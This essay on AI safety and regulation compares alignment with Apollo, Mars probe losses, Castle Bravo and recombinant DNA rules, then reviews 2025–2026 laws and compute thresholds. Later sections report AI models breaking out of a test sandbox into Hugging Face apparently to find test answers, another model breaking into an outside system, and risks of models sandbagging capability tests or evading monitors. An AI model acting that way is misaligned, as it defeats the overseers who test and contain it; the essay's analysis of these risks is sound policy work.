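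In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, George Low, who managed the spacecraft's development at NASA, gave testing most of the credit for its reliability. His engineers dropped command modules onto land 48 times and into water 52 times, and ran lunar modules for 2,652 hours in chambers that simulated the vacuum and temperatures of space. They also shook, heated and cooled individual components before installing them. About 5% failed the vibration test and 10% failed the temperature test, although all had seemed ready to fly.

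The design made mistakes easier to find. Only about 100 wires connected the spacecraft to its rocket, so one person could understand the whole connection and work out how any change would affect it.

NASA tried to learn as much as possible from each flight without attempting more than its people could absorb. The Saturn V rocket's first flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly. NASA repeated it anyway, and the repeat, Apollo 6, suffered major failures from defects nobody had noticed the first time. On Apollo 10, a fuel cell's temperature began to swing up and down. This did no harm, but engineers couldn't be sure the swings would stay small on the next flight. They found the cause within weeks and confirmed it with a full test.

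NASA had also learned from a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and it redesigned the hatch afterwards. Apollo 11 was the first attempt to land people on the Moon, but NASA had been able to survive and study earlier failures.

### Two losses at Mars

Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976, on NASA's first attempt, and worked for six years. Its engineers had expected that they might need to fix problems remotely, so they designed the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

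Yudkowsky tells this story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He concludes that even a space probe with a clever remote repair mechanism is not like a car that you can walk over to and fix, because a fault can disable the mechanism. The same lesson applies to any plan to retrain an AI or shut it down if it misbehaves. But Viking 1 also supports the other side, since it landed successfully on the first try.

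Mars Observer never reached Mars orbit. NASA launched it in September 1992, and the journey went fairly smoothly. On August 21, 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, its computer began to pressurise the fuel system. Flight rules required the transmitter to be off during this step, and NASA never heard from the probe again.

The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) considered about 60 possible failures. It couldn't prove a cause because it had no data from the crucial minutes. It thought the most likely cause was that oxidiser had seeped through valves during the 11-month journey and then reacted with fuel in the tubing.

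NASA originally planned to pressurise Mars Observer's tanks five days after launch, according to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*. The propulsion system came from an Earth-orbiting satellite, and Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023) explains that its designers never meant it to wait for months in space. The Board criticised NASA for relying too much on equipment and procedures from fundamentally different missions, though it found no direct link between this and the loss.

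Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to show that known physics, ground tests and years of careful planning may not be enough. No test on Earth exactly reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. This is a fair point, but if the Board was right about the leak, the change from five days to 11 months was a warning that a more cautious team might have acted on.

### The Castle Bravo bomb test

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Planners expected it to yield 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, but it yielded 15.

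Only 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports, and the designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to do nothing. But the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and greatly increased the yield, as Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?*. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious doses of radiation, and one crew member of a Japanese fishing boat died.

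The designers were experts in a mature science and knew the stakes were high. They knew lithium-7 was an ingredient but left it out of the reactions they thought mattered, a mistake that rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

### What the two sides infer about AI

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was, because they understand today's models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. He also expects the change from a safe AI to one that could kill everyone to be much larger than the change from a test chamber to space.

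Rogero (2025) makes a related argument in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct* by comparing alignment to a Moon launch. A rocket launched straight at the Moon will miss, and its small steering thrusters won't carry enough fuel to correct the error. You need to understand orbital mechanics before you launch, and experiments in the atmosphere can't replace that understanding. Rogero thinks alignment has no equivalent of orbital mechanics yet, and that the launch most likely corresponds to the point at which AIs do nearly all AI research.

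Optimists reply that being unable to retry is different from being unable to experiment. A commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* made this point after SpaceX's Starship rocket exploded on its first full flight in 2023. SpaceX could afford to lose the rocket, so the explosion is weak evidence of what the company could have done if failure had been unacceptable. The commenter suggested asking how much more a first-time success would cost. An extra 10% would be manageable, and even twice the cost would be far from hopeless. Ten times the cost would be a hard political problem, because somebody would have to stop competitors from choosing the cheaper approach.

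Another commenter thought that reducing the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take ten times the money and time, and that no finite budget could reduce it to zero. Neither commenter had data on how cost and reliability are related. But the question is useful because it shifts the dispute from whether first-time success is possible to what people would have to spend and whom they would have to hold back.

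Apollo's success depended on two things that AI developers largely lack. Engineers had a theory that accurately predicted conditions near the Moon, and they could keep the last untested step fairly short. The spacecraft also could not try to pass its tests, as an advanced AI might. AI developers can still copy some of the programme's habits, such as repeating a successful test and explaining a harmless anomaly before moving on.

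### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world and kill almost everyone, so nobody could safely find out by setting off a bomb.

The physicists compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which air that hot would lose energy as radiation. If the losses always exceeded the gains, the reaction would die out. They made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react and still found that the losses were greater. Hans Bethe and others were satisfied during the war that the danger wasn't real. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, which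 also considered the more powerful hydrogen bombs that people hoped to build.

The calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere is probably the best example of theory replacing a trial whose failure would have been catastrophic. It worked because the disaster had one necessary condition, and physicists could show by a wide margin that the condition didn't hold, without predicting the explosion in detail. Nobody has found an equally simple condition for an AI takeover. An AI system, unlike nitrogen, might also look for ways around the safeguards that such an argument relied on.

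The 1946 analysis was not a complete proof. It recommended further work because its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Nielsen observes that bomb physicists got one calculation right and the lithium-7 one wrong, and he is glad it wasn't the other way round.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. If a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the risk only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

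P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster if it does. The second part of the sum is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, while the first part is about one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about 10,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

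The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the one-in-a-hundred figure for it is only an illustration.

A real example comes from particle physics, where critics feared that colliders might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chances as before of a flaw in the argument, and of disaster if there is one, the total risk would still be one in 100,000. When the calculated risk is that small, the total depends almost entirely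 on the quality of the argument.

One safety argument for an earlier collider, which opened in 2000, had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the calculated risk of two in a billion per year. The argument relied partly on evidence that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only exist on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected the calculation for this and found that the risk was still tiny.

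The remedy is to use several independent arguments. In the example above, a second independent argument with the same chance of a flaw would reduce the total risk to roughly one in 100 million. Physicists did something like this for the larger collider at CERN. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the survival of dense stars under cosmic rays showed that the holes couldn't destroy the Earth quickly.

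Arguments about AI may be less independent than they look, since several could rely on the same mistaken idea about how a model thinks. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was at most 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, so another calculation based on the same physics could have repeated his error.

The correction also applies to confident predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% chance of an AI catastrophe, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 50%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 90%, which is still extremely high but no longer near-certain.

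### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI developers to back their systems with mathematical guarantees, because they think tests alone aren't enough for powerful AI. They draw a comparison with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

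Their approach has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a warehouse robot, the world model might include its motors, its sensors and how fast people can walk. The specification might require the robot to stay at least a metre away from anyone. The verifier would try to prove that the robot would never come closer than that in any situation the model allows. The model wouldn't have to predict what each person will do, because the verifier could check every movement a person might make within the model's limits on walking speed. Nobody would need to understand the robot's neural network either, as long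 as the verifier could check the actions it chose.

### A proof covers the model

The main objection is that a proof applies only to the model of the world it uses. If the designers of Castle Bravo had described their bomb in a model that treated lithium-7 as inert, a verifier could have correctly proved that its yield would stay within the expected range, but the actual yield would still have been 15 megatons.

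Engineers who use formal proofs today usually claim much less. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer for errors. The results didn't cover the parachute, the Martian wind or a transistor that might fail. Similarly, in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. A proof that the model couldn't leave that environment wouldn't have applied if it assumed there was no internet connection.

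Dalrymple and colleagues expect this objection and give three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/10,000, that lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. The guarantee then accounts for possible errors in the model, but people still have to estimate ε, and the bomb's designers would probably have set it too low for lithium-7.

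They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take over the world would need an accurate idea of how the world works, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one route well enough to use it, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in a form that people can't read.

Their last reply is that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, because people can argue about a written assumption, test it, or ask what happens if it is false. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and theorists have the same trouble as experimenters working out what matters in a world with superintelligent AI.

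### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal proofs were often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs. They hoped AI would make the work much easier. AI has since become much better at producing formal proofs. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took 30 hours to put the long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

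If a reliable checker verifies a long proof, people can trust it without reading every line, even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it. This removes much of the labour that once made guaranteed safe AI look impractical, at least for problems that people can state precisely.

Ord and colleagues treat an argument as sound only if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the theory or model is inadequate and a separate 0.3% chance of an error in the calculations, so the total chance of a flaw is about 1.3%. Machine checking could remove nearly all of the 0.3%, but the 1% would remain.

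People also have to choose what to prove. Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says and can check a short formal statement against the original, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI to do no harm. Dalrymple and his colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

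Narrower properties are more promising targets for proof. Developers might prove that a program can't send data through a particular channel, or that only someone with the right key can switch off a monitor. An AI could write both the software and the proof. People would still have to read the specification closely, because the checker would accept a valid proof that one channel was blocked even if the specification omitted two others.

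## Making rules for a technology that has not been built

A proof can cover one exit and miss two others, and so can a law. When legislators list the safety measures that AI developers must use, they are choosing for systems nobody has built, and nobody can yet tell them which measures those systems would need. People who agree about this still recommend very different laws, because each recommendation adds an assumption of its own:

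- Require nothing until there is evidence. This assumes that harm will first appear in a form people can survive, and that the law can catch up afterwards.
- Require every plausible measure. This assumes that extra measures cost little, don't interfere with each other, and include the one that matters.
- Require developers to gather evidence. This assumes that people can find the missing knowledge before they need it, and that somebody will act on it.
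- Forbid the decisive trial, which means building an AI that could take over and seeing what it does. This assumes that failure is likely enough to justify giving up the benefits, and that the ban would hold.

### What a needless rule costs, and a missing one

Suppose there are 20 candidate measures, and each costs 1 unit to impose. There is a 90% chance that the AI would be safe without any of them. Otherwise, one particular measure is needed, and omitting it leads to a failure that costs L units.

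Requiring nothing then leads to an average loss of 0.1L. Requiring all 20 measures costs 20, plus an average loss of 0.02L if we suppose that the needed measure is missing from the list one time in five. A research programme costs 2 and identifies the needed measure in time in half the cases, leaving an average loss of about 0.05L. A ban prevents the failure but costs 50 in lost benefits.

| Policy | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
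| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Require nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Require all 20 measures | 20 | 22 | 40 | 220 |
| Require research first | 3 | 7 | 52 | 502 |
| Ban | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each policy has the lowest loss in one column. Two people who agree on every probability could still want opposite laws if one is thinking of a data leak and the other of a takeover.

The results also depend on the invented probabilities. If somebody evades the ban half the time, its cost in the last column rises from 50 to 550, and requiring all 20 measures becomes cheaper. An opponent of the ban can also object that a big enough L would justify almost anything, so whoever relies on the last column has to defend the 10% as well as the 10,000. A legislature can also combine rows, paying for research and imposing the cheapest measures in the meantime.

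### The Collingridge dilemma

The table leaves out timing. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, refiners and engine makers had built their businesses around leaded petrol long before researchers measured the damage it did.

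Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could monitor and easily reverse if wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve this problem. His advice is useful for AI because it doesn't depend on knowing which safety measure is necessary. For example, a developer can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but it can't get back the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, after publishing them.

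Rules can also become entrenched. Agencies hire inspectors, companies build compliance departments, and established firms may come to like a requirement that keeps competitors out. So a rule adopted under uncertainty can stay in force even after it proves unnecessary.

An AI takeover would make the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma worse than he described, because people might no longer be able to correct the problem. Removing lead from petrol was hard, but people could still do it.

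### The case for waiting

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had urged him to do so, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

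*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and several others. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to keep the existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computers. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took the milder position that the more a policy commits society to, the stronger the evidence of risk should be.

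There are good reasons to wait. A law based on a guess is certain to impose costs, and it may lock in the wrong measure. If a legislature in 2007 had required engineers to train deep neural networks one layer at a time, good experiments would have supported the law, but it would have been obsolete within a few years. People can also favor waiting without believing that AI is safe. They may only think that a rule written after the first moderate accident will be better than one written now.

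That last belief is the most vulnerable part of the argument. The argument works if a moderate accident comes first and people learn the right lesson from it, but the two sides disagree about whether that will happen before the first critical try.

### How a high bar can keep the evidence away

Casper and his colleagues reply that somebody has to produce the evidence, and the companies that hold most of it often have reasons not to. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Company lawyers commonly warn engineers against putting safety worries in writing, because an opposing lawyer might read them out in court. A legislature that waits for such documents before acting may wait a long time.

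They also think the available evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They compare calls for more research with the tobacco industry's, quoting a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". They point out that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't show that the article is wrong.

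Casper and colleagues' best point is the distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Knowing little about a technology can justify postponing substantive rules, but it makes process rules more urgent. The paper lists 15 process goals, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying outsiders to assess risks. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of these goals and the United States had met one, by having a government institute for AI safety.

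Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) similarly argues that even if today's safety tests were worthless, that would only be a reason not to make developers pass them, and the government could still ask for the results. It also argues that people can foresee a disaster that has never happened, as geologists did when they expected Mount St. Helens to erupt after more than a century of quiet. But those geologists could study deposits from the volcano's many earlier eruptions, and there are no past AI takeovers to study.

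Separating the two kinds of rule removes much of the disagreement. Bommasani's group also called for registration, testing and incident reports, though it didn't say what regulators should do about them. Process rules can't settle the rest, because they produce evidence about existing systems, some of it from tests that may not represent real use. A report on this year's model might still leave a legislature guessing about the future system that matters. Process rules are still worth having, but in the table, researching first was the best policy only when a failure would be bad but bearable.

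### When one unknown measure changes everything

The sixth measure, U, would make the five on the list redundant, but nobody has thought of it yet. A law should ideally still make sense after somebody discovers U. It should also still work if something unnoticed, such as a model's own limitations, has been keeping everyone safe and then disappears.

| Form of rule | Somebody discovers a measure that is enough by itself | A hidden protection disappears |
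| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed measures | Developers go on paying for the old list | The listed measures are still in place |
| Required outcomes | Developers can switch to the new measure | Developers may already have dropped measures that looked useless |
| Duties to test and disclose | Others may learn of the measure, but nobody has to use it | Tests may give a warning, if anyone varies the right condition |
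| Triggers tied to capability | The effect depends on what the trigger requires | Developers have to look again as models improve |
| Bans | People go without the benefits until somebody lifts the ban | No dangerous system is running |

Prescribed measures do worst in the middle column and fairly well in the last one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, prescribes one such measure. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most capable systems, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. Such a switch costs little to keep, even if it proves unnecessary. But it is useless if nobody knows when to press it, and it can't shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

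An outcome rule might require the chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in a million per year, by whatever means. Such a rule would let a developer who found U drop everything else, but it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can measure how much a factory pollutes a river, but no feasible number of trials could confirm a failure rate of one in a million, and regulators might not get a chance to act after the first violation. In practice, regulators enforcing an outcome rule for advanced AI would have to judge an argument that the outcome will hold.

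A capability trigger is a threshold at which another rule starts to apply. For example, a developer might have to present evidence of safety once its model can do a certain share of AI research by itself. A trigger copes well with U if the rule it activates accepts any convincing evidence, but badly if that rule is a fixed list of requirements. Triggers also depend on accurate measurements of capability, which are harder to get if a model can deliberately underperform.

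### The laws at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed. He signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, describe how they reduce them, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and publish a report before releasing a model. The law protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

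SB 53 therefore mostly requires companies to test and disclose, and computing power determines when that duty applies. It doesn't say which safety measures a company must use, so if U were discovered, the company would only have to rewrite its framework. The law is weak in that each company largely sets its own standard. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept another as its real policy (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

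The law's first big test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one server that connected their sandbox to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing too. The following month Newsom signed two more bills, which created the first state system for independent AI audits, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*

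Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that the legislature first passed went further, with an outcome rule that forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and to reduce any "systemic" risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The duty to reduce risks is partly an outcome rule, because the Act largely lets developers choose the measures. A voluntary code of practice gives the details,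 and the Commission's allies in industry and research can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law.

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent of SB 53 or RAISE. The proposed FRONTIER Act would turn their approach into federal law and add an emergency power to shut systems down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz worries most that the act would permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules, even if the federal official in charge chose not to enforce anything.

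### Measuring danger in operations

All three laws decide which models to cover at least partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer knows roughly what this number will be before training starts, which makes it attractive for regulating a model that doesn't exist yet. Lawmakers care about a model's capabilities, but nobody can test those until the model has been built.

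In December 2026, Kaplan revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, so a model could be among the most capable in the world and still fall below California's threshold. A company that has trained at least one model above the threshold must publish a framework, but its models below it don't need their own reports.

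Kaplan didn't say which models he meant. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) thought that the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, and also Opus 5.5, had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the law still covers Anthropic's strongest models, but by a margin that better training methods could soon remove. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today, and developers cut that number by two-thirds each year. After two years it takes about 5.6 × 10²⁵, which is under California's threshold. After four years it takes about 6.2 × 10²⁴, which is also under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

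IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the law does not cover the Hugging Face incident because of the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. McCandlish thinks that threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

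Other researchers have also worried that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Both problems can occur at once. As computing gets cheaper, more models that are no longer special exceed a fixed threshold, while better methods let a few dangerous ones stay below it.

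Newsom anticipated part of this when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold.

How much the flaw matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* argues that regulators should use thresholds only to identify models for closer scrutiny, update them over time, and add other measures. If crossing the threshold only means more paperwork, setting it too low does little harm, as Casper and his colleagues say. If the threshold decided which models a company could train, setting it too low or too high would be serious. The EU handles this best, since the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's technology department will recommend changes to the definitions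 each year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

Replacing compute with another single number wouldn't necessarily help. OpenAI has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, but such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers who reached a limit on pretraining might do more reinforcement learning instead, and badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

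### Rules that came before the evidence

Biologists once made strict rules for a new technology before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Other strains of this bacterium live in the human gut, and some colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put the experiment off, and in 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment.

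About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976, when nobody had yet seen recombinant DNA hurt anyone. The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned some experiments.

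Researchers tested whether the rules were necessary only after the rules had been made. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH wanted to find out whether a gut bacterium could pass on a tumour virus. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily and doesn't make people ill. They put its DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and checked whether the mice became infected. The guidelines required the highest level of containment, so the team had to wait for a suitable laboratory and did the work in 1978 at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

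The bacteria didn't infect the mice. In related experiments, the team put two joined copies of the polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting this virus did infect mice, though much less readily than polyoma itself. Critics cited that result to argue that the team had overstated how reassuring the experiments were. Still, putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it far less dangerous, the reverse of what people had feared.

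The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and within a few years most of the common experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Thousands of laboratories then worked under the looser rules without causing the epidemics people had imagined. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole effort as a mistake.

The NIH's rules delayed some research by a few years, including the experiment that helped to show they were too strict. Casper's opponents worry about this kind of harm. But the industry survived, and scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, while the original guidelines were still in force. The NIH could also revise its guidelines without a new law, so its mistake was easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended. The delay seems reasonable as a precaution against a possible epidemic.

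### Why AI may not follow the same course

The polyoma experiment answered the question because it tested almost exactly what people feared, using a virus that was harmless to the people doing the test. If the bacteria had been dangerous, the result would have been some sick mice in a sealed laboratory. Nobody has found an experiment for AI takeover that is both as close to the feared event and as safe. The AI systems used as stand-ins are weaker than the system in question, and an AI system, unlike polyoma DNA, might detect that it is being tested.

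The NIH relaxed the guidelines a little at a time, using each step to test whether weaker precautions were enough, and could have restored the earlier ones if people had fallen ill. Removing the precautions around an advanced AI one at a time might work in the same way until a step led to serious harm that restoring them could not undo.

The government could also enforce the biologists' rules by withdrawing funding from laboratories that ignored them. AI developers, by contrast, get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want the next model sooner. The biologists also managed to pause in 1974, when their field was small and the commercial rewards were still years away.

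The precedent shows that strict early rules needn't be permanent or ruin a field. It gives less reason to hope that a decisive experiment will show which rules people can drop.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Regulators could also hold back models that passed a capability threshold without safeguards to match.

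The most unusual part is a limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no people involved. One way would be to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

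A wait gives people more time to find the right safety measure, even if nobody yet knows which one is necessary. But 90 days may not be enough. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system. The slowdown would also be moderate. If a company produces a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations in three years from six to four, or by less if older models kept doing the research during the wait.

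Critics who want stronger rules have made similar complaints. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the plan would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then carry on as before with official approval. Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would be effective, since a company that wanted to game them probably could.

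The White House adviser David Sacks attacked the plan from the other side. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it. The usual argument is that audits, evaluators and compliance departments cost every company about the same, so they hurt small companies most. AI Central makes this argument and adds that none of the autumn's proposals dealt with the engineering decisions that had let OpenAI's models escape.

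Anthropic's record gives the suspicion some support. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but says the only federal bill the company has backed would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says a federal law should mostly set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further. Rules can also be designed to limit the damage to competitors. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and a wait before using a much stronger model would mostly affect the companies that have one.

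The charge is a good reason to look closely at who would pay for each rule. But we can't use it to determine whether an AI would be safe without that rule, since a rule could be very profitable for Anthropic and still be necessary.

### Making failure survivable

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI's effects arrive more than its abilities will. They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

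Resilience means being able to absorb a failure and recover. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from a hostile AI, a careless one and an ordinary power cut, without anyone having to predict which will happen. Resilience is a good approach when we know little about AI safety measures, because it doesn't rely on any of them. It moves the world toward the left-hand columns of the cost table, where waiting and research do well.

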